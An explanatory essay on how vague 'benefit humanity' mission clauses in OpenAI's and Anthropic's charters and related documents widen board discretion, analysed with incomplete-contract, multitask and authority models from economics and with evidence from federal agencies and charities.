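# Does vague mission language in AI company charters create unaccountable discretion?

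## What do AI companies promise in their mission documents?

Three leading AI developers say they work for the benefit of humanity: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have also put that aim into their certificates of incorporation, the documents that founders file with a US state to create a company. A certificate's mission clause is the sentence that states the public purpose the company must pursue.

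Nobody has a way to measure humanity's benefit. So when that aim conflicts with, say, a launch date or a large contract, a person or board has to decide what the mission requires, and it matters whether anyone outside the company can hold them to account. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

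### The mission clauses

Under its certificate, OpenAI's purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), signed by lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees, dates the wording to an amendment of 23 April 2020. The original certificate of December 2015, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, stated a more modest purpose. The company would "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" and seek to open-source the results "when applicable". An outsider could have checked most of that by looking at where the money went. The 2020 clause replaced an activity with an outcome for the whole world, which is much harder to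 check.

Anthropic's clause has changed too. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) looked through copies of its certificates and found that the earliest, from 2021, committed the company to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have the company "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, uses almost the same words.

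The two clauses commit the companies to different things, though they look interchangeable. Anthropic has to develop AI responsibly. OpenAI has to ensure a result, and nothing in the quoted clause obliges it to build AGI itself. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, once said that the true mission was for AGI to go well, whoever built it. Taken literally, OpenAI's promise is more demanding, since no single company controls how AGI turns out. It is also easier to interpret at will, because almost any action can be presented as contributing to a good outcome for humanity.

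Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. But it is a subsidiary of Google, a conventional for-profit company whose own best-known pledge shows how little such a promise can mean. Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 investor prospectus. Ortutay notes that the motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it.

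### Four legal forms

A nonprofit may earn money but may not distribute profits to the people who control it. It must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, supervises it on the public's behalf.

OpenAI invented the capped-profit structure. Investors put money into a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled, their returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. When someone asked Brockman in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation instead, he said it needed to "custom-write rules".

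A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Few PBCs are publicly traded. Two that are, the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

In a trust, trustees hold property or rights for a purpose or for other people. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) introduced corporate lawyers to Anthropic's trust, which holds a special class of shares. Those shares carry no right to profits but generally let the trustees elect a majority of the company's board.

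The companies took up these forms in the following order:

- 2015: OpenAI starts as a Delaware nonprofit. Google already owns DeepMind.
- 2019: OpenAI adds the capped-profit subsidiary.
- 2021: Anthropic's earliest known certificate sets out a public benefit, as a PBC's must.
- 2023: Anthropic's trust is public knowledge.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its for-profit arm into a PBC, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control, as the company explains in OpenAI's *Our structure*. The profit caps end.
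- October 2026: Anthropic files to go public, keeping both the PBC form and the trust.

### Which documents have force

A company's mission can appear in half a dozen places, and a reader who treats them as equal will go wrong quickly.

The certificate of incorporation ranks highest among a company's mission documents. Courts in Delaware and California interpret it much like a contract. In Delaware, as the Not for Private Gain letter points out, an action that clearly threatens a charity's stated goals can be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal power.

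Contracts, including agreements with regulators, rank next after the certificate because they bind only the parties to them, though their terms are often far more specific. The main example is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed as a condition of its restructuring. It commits the new PBC to the same mission as the nonprofit and sends disputes to a San Francisco court. Neither side can end it alone.

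Published charters and safety frameworks rank third. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. On its own, a charter or framework is a statement of intent that the company can rewrite. It gains force when something stronger refers to it. For example, the California memorandum requires OpenAI's PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, and some state law now attaches penalties to certain frameworks.

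The mission statement on a nonprofit's tax return is an even weaker source of duties, because it only describes a purpose established elsewhere. An officer does sign the return under penalty of perjury, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can consult it when judging whether the organisation deserves its tax exemption. Slogans are the weakest source, with virtually no legal force.

OpenAI's documents show why the ranking matters. In April 2023, its mission had three different wordings. The certificate had the 2020 phrase about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a company in the OpenAI group, gave the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits everyone, and put that mission ahead of profit. Tax returns from the period had a longer text that included the word "safely". Whether OpenAI promised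 safety therefore depends on which document is consulted.

### The OpenAI Charter

In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles for carrying out its mission. It is the fullest account any of these companies has given of what benefiting humanity might involve, and parts of it are concrete.

The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A tester could start by comparing systems with humans in each occupation. But "most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours people work or the wages they earn, and these would give different dates for the arrival of AGI.

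OpenAI's Charter also contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Here the duty comes from nonprofit law. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and in OpenAI's case the office takes those to be "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The Charter's sentence adds no test of whether a particular decision honours the duty.

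OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. So it committed to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

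This promise would require a greater sacrifice from OpenAI than any other in the Charter, and it gives a probability that would trigger it. But OpenAI could very easily avoid it. The probability is only an example of a trigger, and OpenAI would presumably make the forecast itself. More important, OpenAI can always conclude that no rival is value-aligned. The 2025 open letter suggested that the attorneys general ask whether OpenAI holds that other frontier companies are not aligned with the mission, and on what grounds. By September 2026 the same campaigners, in Not for Private Gain (2026), were still asking OpenAI to confirm that it stood by the commitment and to describe any preparation for carrying it out.

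| Wording in the Charter | Could an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- |
| AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work" | Partly. Tests are possible, but "most" has no unit and nobody has the job of declaring the result. |
| AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | No. There is no baseline, and no rule for changes that help many people and hurt some. |
| Avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power" | No. Everything depends on "unduly". |
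| Acting to "minimize conflicts of interest" | Partly. Directors' shareholdings are facts, but "minimize" sets no limit. |
| A rival with a "better-than-even chance" of AGI within two years | Partly. It is a number, but forecasters will disagree about it. |
| A rival that is "value-aligned" | No. |
| To "stop competing with and start assisting" that rival | Yes, for the most part. Outsiders would notice. |

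The actions in this table are easier to check than the conditions that set them off.

### What happened to "safely"

US nonprofits briefly describe their mission in their annual tax returns. OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 contain six different wordings, which *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) lays out year by year.

The first mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way that would most benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. It removed the line about sharing in 2018 and the words "as a whole" in 2020. In 2021 it changed the aim to building general-purpose AI, and said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself rather than help the world do so. In 2022 it added the word "safely", in the phrase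 "safely benefits humanity". In the return for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence, which says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This cut removed both the safety language and the statement that OpenAI was free from the need to generate a financial return.

The change drew wide attention after Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, spotted it. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* presents his view that the edits "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He also worries that it will be hard, legally, to hold either the foundation's board or the company's accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it.

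The first of these claims goes further than the evidence. The mission statement on a tax return is separate from the mission clause in OpenAI's certificate, so deleting a word from the return does not amend the clause. The phrase on OpenAI's 2024 return had been in its certificate since April 2020, well before "safely" appeared on a tax form. Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but the texts in the same article show it only for 2022 and 2023. The looser phrase "safe AI technology" appears in all the returns before 2024. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still includes "safely benefits humanity" in a later passage on the board's safety committee. OpenAI says its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

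Still, somebody at OpenAI chose to drop the language and signed the return in November 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring, which is some evidence of the company's priorities. Ebrahim's legal worry is the stronger point. Delaware's attorney general describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so a regulator can argue that benefit implies safety, but that is harder than pointing to the word in the mission statement.

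### Three things people call vagueness

Complaints that these missions are vague run together at least three separate problems.

Some of the vagueness is in single words. None of the quoted clauses defines "benefit" or "responsibly." Defining them would remove that vagueness, and Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* proposes using the new PBC's charter to set out in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity.

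Definitions would not settle what to do when two goals conflict. If Anthropic defined benefit as lives saved, its directors would still have to balance lives against stockholders' returns, and their duty to balance doesn't specify how much weight to give each. In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" and also that it feared a competitive race, but apart from the stop-and-assist promise it gave no rule for choosing between them. Companies can state a priority, either by choice or because someone requires it. Under the California memorandum, directors of OpenAI's PBC must consider only the mission, not stockholders' money, on safety and security issues.

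A mission clause can leave out who decides whether a rival is value-aligned or whether an issue counts as one of safety. In that case, the board decides. OpenAI's early bylaws, which it filed with California in 2017, gave the board all the corporation's powers. They also made the directors the corporation's only members, with the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, so the people who interpreted the mission were accountable to no one else inside the organisation.

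### A test for promises

All three problems widen discretion, which here means the range of choices a decision-maker can make without breaking a rule that someone could enforce. Discretion is not bad in itself, and a company working on a technology that changes every few months will need a good deal of it. Whether it is accountable depends on the answers to four questions, which apply to any promise a company makes:

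1. Is there a standard, so that one can tell keeping the promise from breaking it?
2. Who has the information to apply the standard?
3. Who is entitled to enforce it?
4. What follows a breach?

Under the California memorandum, OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any change in the PBC's mission. This requirement is specific, and the attorney general can tell whether the notice came and go to court if it did not. The consequence of a breach is less clear, since the memorandum sets no penalty and a judge would decide.

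There is no agreed standard for judging whether a company's work "benefits all of humanity." The attorney general can at least enforce the nonprofit's mission, but would have to prove a breach without such a standard and with most of the evidence inside the company.

Many promises can be checked only in part. Under the same memorandum, OpenAI's PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". Anyone can check whether the report is late, but for now the people who write it largely decide whether it demonstrates progress.

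## Why would a goal nobody can measure give power to insiders?

Since the 1930s, economists have studied who makes decisions inside organisations, usually with examples from outside AI, such as coal deliveries and teachers' pay. Their basic answer is that whoever controls an organisation decides everything its contracts and charter leave open. A goal that no outsider can check leaves a great deal open, so it gives the people in control more to decide.

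### Contracts with gaps

Every deal has costs beyond its price, which economists call transaction costs. The parties have to foresee what might go wrong, agree what to do about it, write that down, and prove a breach if one happens. Starting in the 1970s, Oliver Williamson built a theory of the firm on these costs. According to *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), most of that work dealt with wasteful bargaining once a deal is under way, and with how bringing both sides into one firm can reduce it.

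In the summer of 1983, Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman were working on a related puzzle, which was why one company would ever buy another when it could just sign a contract with it. They realised that real contracts leave out important things, and that somebody must have the right to decide about those. They called this right residual control and argued that owning an asset means having it. The owner decides how to use the asset wherever no contract specifies its use. Hart, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2016, later developed the theory with John Moore.

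In Hart's example, a power plant next to a coal mine signs a long-term contract for coal, which can't list every possible impurity. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter because high-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner may have the right to deliver it, and can demand a high price to stop because the plant would otherwise have to haul coal from somewhere else. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, it could order the manager to dig low-ash coal and fire a manager who refused. The gap in the contract is the same in both cases, and it benefits whoever owns the mine.

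Private prisons are a closer comparison to a company with a public mission. Governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education in detail. But Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that these contracts leave large gaps on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaching its contract.

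An AI company's mission clause is like one of these contracts, but with far less detail. The coal contract sets a price and a quantity but doesn't cover ash. "Benefits all of humanity" specifies almost nothing, so the board decides what it requires.

A gap can exist even when everyone involved knows whether the company met its goal. An unverifiable goal is one whose achievement an outsider such as a court cannot establish, even if insiders can judge it. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that this shouldn't matter much, because two parties who both know a fact can sign a contract that gets them to reveal it. In the coal case, it would work like this:

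1. The mine's manager announces what the coal cost to produce, and the contract sets the payment accordingly.
2. The plant can accept that figure or challenge it by naming a lower one. If it challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party.
3. The manager must then say whether she will supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures.
4. If she agrees, she has given herself away, since she would lose money at that price if her first figure were true. The plant collects the fine. If she refuses, the plant pays a fine for a false challenge.

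Under such a scheme, fully rational people would tell the truth from the start. But Hart knows of no real contract that uses one, and concludes that people aren't rational enough for it. A simpler obstacle for an AI company's mission is that the scheme needs two parties who both know the truth, and the public knows far less than the company does. Even the company may not know the answer to some questions, such as whether a new model will do more good than harm over ten years.

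Investors can hold insiders to account more easily because courts can verify financial results. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied contracts between venture capitalists and start-ups, and found that control often depends on these results. For example, the venture capitalist may gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. Nobody could write a similar clause for when humanity's benefit falls below a stated level, because the mission doesn't include a number or event that a judge could check.

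### What the nonprofit form prevents

When nobody can check the quality of a good or service, one old response is to stop the seller from profiting by lowering that quality. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out this idea, known as contract failure, in 1980. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 article in the Columbia Law Review, calls it the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

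Suppose you pay an organisation to feed strangers in another country. You will never see whether the food arrived. The owners of an ordinary business could deliver half the food and keep the rest of your money. A nonprofit's managers could also deliver only half, but they are not allowed to take the savings as profit. They gain less by cheating, so you have some reason to trust them.

The ban covers little besides profits. Hart notes that running a private prison as a nonprofit would discourage managers from hiring cheap guards, but probably wouldn't solve the problem, because they could use the savings to raise salaries. Many of the rewards of running an organization also aren't paid in money. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in their model of the conflict between managers and investors, counted the satisfaction of pursuing a vision for the company and the pleasure of being chief executive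 among the manager's private benefits. Those benefits could easily matter more than a dividend to someone who runs a leading AI laboratory.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that Hansmann's theory of contract failure makes sense for donors but muddles the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms. It also argues that comparing a nonprofit manager's gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's is a methodological mistake.

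The distinction between donors and customers is useful for AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT can judge fairly well whether an answer helped, but not whether OpenAI cut a safety test short. If it did, people who have never used ChatGPT would bear some of the consequences. Like the strangers waiting for food, they are neither donors nor customers and have no contract with anyone.

The ban also now covers less of the industry than the word "nonprofit" suggests. It binds the OpenAI Foundation, but not OpenAI's for-profit arm or Anthropic, which are both public benefit corporations.

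### Paying for the part you can measure

Companies often try to align employees' interests with their own by paying for results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why this can go wrong when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. Their main example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which appear in test scores, and higher-order thinking, which doesn't. A bonus for test scores makes the teacher work harder on basic skills, partly by spending less time on higher-order thinking.

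Their model gives a formula for the best bonus on the measured task:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·σ₁²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

- α₁ is the bonus per unit of measured performance.
- B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task gets more burdensome as the worker does more of it.
- C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the worker's time and energy.
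- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the amount of luck or error in the measurement.

The numerator is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus drives out. Suppose B₁, C₁₁, C₂₂ and r·σ₁² all equal 1. If the tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 0.5. If C₁₂ is 0.5 and the two tasks are equally valuable, the best bonus drops to about 0.29. If C₁₂ is still 0.5 but the unmeasured task is twice as valuable as the measured one, the best bonus is zero, even with a perfect test, because measurement error appears only in the denominator.

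Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a starker result for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure care and attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract of the simple type they study is a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, because with any bonus the builder would put all their effort into speed.

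An AI company can measure its revenue, users and valuation, but not how much it benefits humanity. Technology companies usually pay staff partly in shares, so employees can gain a great deal when the valuation rises. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that this incentive is the main weakness in the design of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies weakened the influence of ordinary shareholders, but they gave equity to employees and came to depend on large technology companies for money and computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push both companies towards profit.

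That's a fair application of the model, but a share price partly reflects safety, since a disaster traced to a company's product would probably wreck the company's value. The price mostly leaves out harm that falls on outsiders and that nobody can trace back to the company.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found in their model that an employer who can't reward the important task with bonuses can instead restrict the activities that compete with it. A salesperson on commission can have plenty of freedom during working hours because the commission gives them a reason to keep selling, while a bureaucrat on a fixed salary needs tighter rules. They also found that employers should, where possible, give the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the unmeasurable ones to another with weak incentives.

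By that logic, a company with an unmeasurable mission should give its mission guardians (the directors or trustees who can put the mission above investors' wishes) flat pay and strict rules on outside interests. But flat pay works in the renovation example because the builder enjoys working up to a point and is happy to split the time however the owner likes. A guardian with strong opinions about the mission will be less willing to follow someone else's priorities.

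### Three options and a missing weight

The financial economist Michael Jensen argued in the early 2000s that a manager with several objectives in effect has none. A manager told to raise both profit and market share can do so for a while, but eventually raising one reduces the other, and the manager has no rule for choosing between them. Jensen thought many managers would like having several objectives, because nobody could show that they had failed. He proposed giving them a single objective, the long-run value of the firm.

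A small example shows how this works for an AI mission. Suppose a company has finished a powerful model, and its mission is to benefit humanity through both safety and wide access. It has three options, each scored out of 10:

| Option | Safety | Access | Total if w = 0.4 | Total if w = 0.55 | Total if w = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 3 | 9 | **6.6** | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Release in six months | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | **6.2** | 6.8 |
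| Never release | 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.95 | **7.3** |

Here w is the weight on safety and 1 − w is the weight on access. The total for releasing now is 3w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 6w. The total for waiting six months is 4 + 4w, and for never releasing it is 1 + 9w. So releasing now is best when w is below 0.5, waiting is best between 0.5 and 0.6, and never releasing is best above 0.6.

Each of the three options is the right choice for somebody who sincerely wants to benefit humanity. If the mission gives no value for w, it excludes none of them, and the directors can choose whichever they like and then announce the weight that justifies it. The mission would only exclude an option that is worse than another on both counts. For example, an option with scores of 2 and 8 is worse than immediate release at any weight.

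Adding a rule that the company may not release a model with a safety score below 7 would exclude immediate release without anyone having to settle what w is. The directors would keep some discretion, since they would still choose between waiting and never releasing, but they would lose the option most tempting to a company short of money.

The scores matter as much as the weight. Suppose everyone agrees that w is 0.55, so the company should wait. If the staff who run the tests raise the safety score for immediate release from 3 to 4, its total rises to 6.25, which beats the 6.2 for waiting. Honest testers might well disagree by that one point. With the minimum of 7 in place, the staff would have to add four points, which is much harder to do quietly. It isn't impossible, though, so the rule still depends on the people who do the scoring.

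A mission that lists many goals without weighting them has the defect Jensen described. Having two goals is fine. If the charter fixes their relative weights, they combine into one objective, and if it sets a minimum for one of them, outsiders can check whether the company meets it.

These companies also say they don't want Jensen's solution, because they adopted their missions in the belief that profit was a poor guide to safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that Hart and Luigi Zingales reject it on economic grounds. They argue that governments can't regulate every harm perfectly, and that it is sometimes cheaper for a company to avoid causing a harm than for someone else to clean it up. They would rather have companies pursue what shareholders want, including their moral preferences. This has some appeal, but companies would again have to decide how to weigh several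 goals.

### The board's power and the management's

Even when the board holds residual control, directors often have less power than they appear to have, so they may not be the insiders to worry about. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a subordinate looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The superior can also investigate, though this takes time and effort, and she can always overrule the recommendation. If she has learned enough to form her own view, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she does best to approve the recommendation, because a blind choice would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without a formal right to decide.

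Suppose a board learns enough to judge for itself 20% of the time, and management does so 90% of the time. The board can always overrule management, but it has real control only in the 20% of cases where it can judge for itself. In another 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), it approves what management wants. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough, and nothing happens.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision and several superiors who must agree before they intervene. They say that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. An AI company's board meets occasionally and has to judge highly technical work, often close to a launch.

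An unmeasurable goal makes it harder for the board to judge insiders' work. A board that cares about profit can read accounts checked by outside auditors, but one that cares about humanity's benefit has to investigate for itself or rely on the people whose work it is judging. Those people may also withhold information. In the model, when their goals differ enough, a subordinate may tell a superior less if she has formal authority, for fear of how she will use the information.

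Reputation could in principle discipline insiders whom the board can't. Government officials rarely get bonuses, but they want to look capable to future employers and political superiors. In *The economics of career concerns, part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole model officials with this motive and find that it weakens when an agency has several missions. It weakens further when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency is pursuing. Outsiders find it hard to credit officials for success or blame them for failure without knowing what they were trying to do.

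They also conclude that agencies with multiple missions get less autonomy as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic have done the reverse by combining a very broad mission with boards that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes as having "outsized discretion".

### The case for open wording

Companies also have good reasons to leave a mission open, some of them given by the same economists, so none of this proves that missions should be precise.

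The most obvious reason for vague language is that nobody can foresee what AI will be able to do. When OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable", they could not know what that technology would be. Publishing a small research model is harmless, but publishing one that can break into computer systems may not be. If they had left out "when applicable", they would have bound their successors to a rule that made sense for the first kind of model but perhaps not for the second.

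Hart and Moore built a model of this trade-off between flexible and rigid contracts. A buyer wants a product worth 20, which will cost the seller either 10 or 16 to make. The buyer and seller sign before they know which. A rigid contract fixes the price at 10, so if the cost turns out to be 16, there is no sale. A flexible contract lets the buyer pick any price from 10 to 16 later, so there is always a sale.

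Flexibility also has a drawback. When the product costs 10 to make and the buyer picks a price of 10, the seller knows that the contract allowed 16, feels cheated out of 6, and does slightly worse work without breaking the contract. Suppose this costs the buyer half the grievance, or 3. Then the rigid contract is better for the buyer if the chance of the high cost is below three in seven, about 43%, and the flexible contract is better if the chance is above that.

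Hart, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder tested the idea in an experiment where students played buyers and sellers and the chance of the high cost was fairly low. Buyers chose the rigid contract a significant fraction of the time, although fully rational players would always have chosen the flexible one. Buyers earned more with the rigid contract because sellers rarely retaliated over a price they had agreed to in advance. When buyers could renegotiate, the rigid contract did even better relative to the flexible one.

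So flexibility is worthwhile when surprises are common, and AI has had many. But the experiment also suggests a middle course of fixing the terms and allowing the parties to change them openly. Neither contract in the model settles who ought to have the discretion. In the flexible version the buyer has it, and the seller resents that.

Another argument for open wording is that people game precise targets. The multitask model shows how this happens even among honest workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a case of cheating, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her geography students answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. An AI company that had to pass a particular safety test would have reason to train its models to pass that test, whether or not this made them safer.

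This is a strong argument against paying people according to a target, but a weaker one against rules that forbid something, such as the minimum safety score. A company gets no reward for exceeding a minimum, so once it has passed, it has no reason to neglect everything else for a higher score. A company far below the minimum has a strong reason to cheat, though, so much depends on who runs the test.

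The most attractive argument is that people who believe in the mission don't need a measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if the worker and the employer want the same thing, the employer gets the ideal result without incentive pay. Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, sees this as the point of the nonprofit form, because removing the profit motive lets people act directly on other motives through a mission. Dewatripont and colleagues likewise find that professionalisation can create a sense of mission in an agency. Many people did join AI companies because they were worried about AI.

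Trusting such people also encourages them to work harder. Aghion and Tirole show that subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they know a superior can't overrule them. Safety researchers who expect management to ignore their findings will presumably look less hard for problems. In Hart's account, the warden of a private prison has a stronger incentive than a state employee to develop good rehabilitation programmes, for much the same reason that the warden has more chances to cut corners.

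Outsiders can't easily tell a believer from someone who only says the right things, and a company that also pays in shares will attract both. Believers can disagree, too. In the three-option example, two directors with weights of 0.45 and 0.65 might both be sincere, yet one would release the model today and the other would never release it.

### When discretion does harm

Discretion is most dangerous when the people who have it want something different from what the mission requires, they know things outsiders don't, and nobody can remove them.

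Secrecy hardly matters if a board wants exactly what the public wants, because it would make the same choice whether or not anyone was watching. But their interests can differ even when a company's owners all mean well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes an example from Hart and Zingales, in which a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by making it dirty. Each small shareholder knows that one vote won't decide the matter, and so feels little responsibility and takes the money. Managers who want to keep their jobs may make the company dirty before a bidder does. Founders can block takeovers, for instance with shares that carry extra votes, but this gives the discretion to the founders.

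If outsiders could see everything, they could at least object in time, and a superior with the formal authority to intervene could do so. But information alone wouldn't settle how much weight to give safety, because two people can read the same test results and disagree about whether to release a model.

The power to remove someone works even when the standard is vague. Voters can vote out a government without defining good government. But removal without information punishes bad luck along with bad decisions, and people who fear it will serve the interests of whoever can remove them.

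*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines mission guardians at OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals", answerable to nobody but themselves. They argue that a company can't give its guardians incentives to benefit society because that goal is too open-ended. The usual worry is that guardians will do too little and give way to investors. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, and hurt both the investors and the mission.

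One remedy is to let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic does. Fried and Reiter think this protects investors but acknowledge that it also makes the guardians less able to resist them. Investors can use this power to remove a guardian who is reckless, but also one whose decision was right but very expensive.

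## What happened when other organisations had vague missions?

Government agencies, charities and an ice cream company had broad public missions long before AI companies did. Organisations with vague goals often have weak oversight too, which makes it hard for researchers to tell which of the two causes trouble. The difference matters because a company can fix vague wording by rewriting its charter, but weak oversight lasts until a regulator, a donor or a court does more.

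### Government agencies

The most direct evidence on vague goals comes from the US government. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, used measures they had developed earlier, which treat ambiguity as the leeway people have in interpreting a goal. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Mission comprehension ambiguity** is leeway in understanding the mission statement. They measured it by how hard the statement is to read.
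- **Directive ambiguity** is leeway in turning the mission into instructions for specific actions.
- **Evaluative ambiguity** is leeway in judging progress. It is high when an agency's performance indicators are subjective or only count how much work the staff did.
- **Priority ambiguity** is leeway in ranking goals, and it rises with the number of goals.

Chun and Rainey compared these measures with a survey of federal employees. They found that agencies with more directive and evaluative ambiguity did worse on managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and quality of work, even after many statistical controls. Agencies with more priority ambiguity did worse on managerial effectiveness. Chun and Rainey don't list mission comprehension ambiguity among their negative results.

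That last detail is relevant to AI companies because it suggests that a vague mission statement does little harm if somebody has turned it into clear instructions and measures. But the study can't show that clearer goals would have made any agency better, because some work is harder to specify. Diplomats, for example, have vaguer goals than officials who pay pensions, and might rate their own productivity lower whatever their mission said.

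Vague goals may also affect how much staff care. *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies* (Jung and Rainey, 2011) measured goal ambiguity using the White House budget office's ratings of agencies, and motivation using a separate survey of employees. Where goals were more ambiguous, employees were less likely to say that their duty as public servants motivated them to do a good job. This is some evidence against the argument that people who believe in a mission don't need it to be precise.

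### Charities

The research on charities mostly compares states that oversee them closely with states that don't. It does not examine how the charities' missions are worded.

*The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* (Fisman and Hubbard, 2003) studied 4,546 US nonprofits that filed tax returns every year from 1987 to 1996. It scored each state from 0 to 8 by the attorney general's powers over charities, such as the power to issue subpoenas. Of the two states that supervise OpenAI, California scored 8 and Delaware scored 1. The scores date from 1974, though the statutes had hardly changed by the time of the study.

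Fisman and Hubbard reasoned that managers can misuse savings more easily than income needed for this year's bills. One of their examples is the Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii worth $10 billion in 1997, whose trustees diverted money to political donations and to companies they owned. A journalist exposed the case.

The study found no systematic link between a state's score and the size of its nonprofits' savings, but nonprofits in stricter states got a larger share of their revenue from donations. After controlling for industry, size and state income, each extra power was associated with an increase of about 0.36 percentage points in that share. The gap between Delaware's score and California's would correspond to a difference of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with an average donation share of 14%. Donors may give more when they think someone is monitoring nonprofits.

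Regulators also need staff to use their legal powers. Fisman and Hubbard found that the number of full-time enforcement staff in each state, adjusted for population, correlated closely with the state's legal powers. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, wrote in 2024 that attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to enforce nonprofits' duties adequately.

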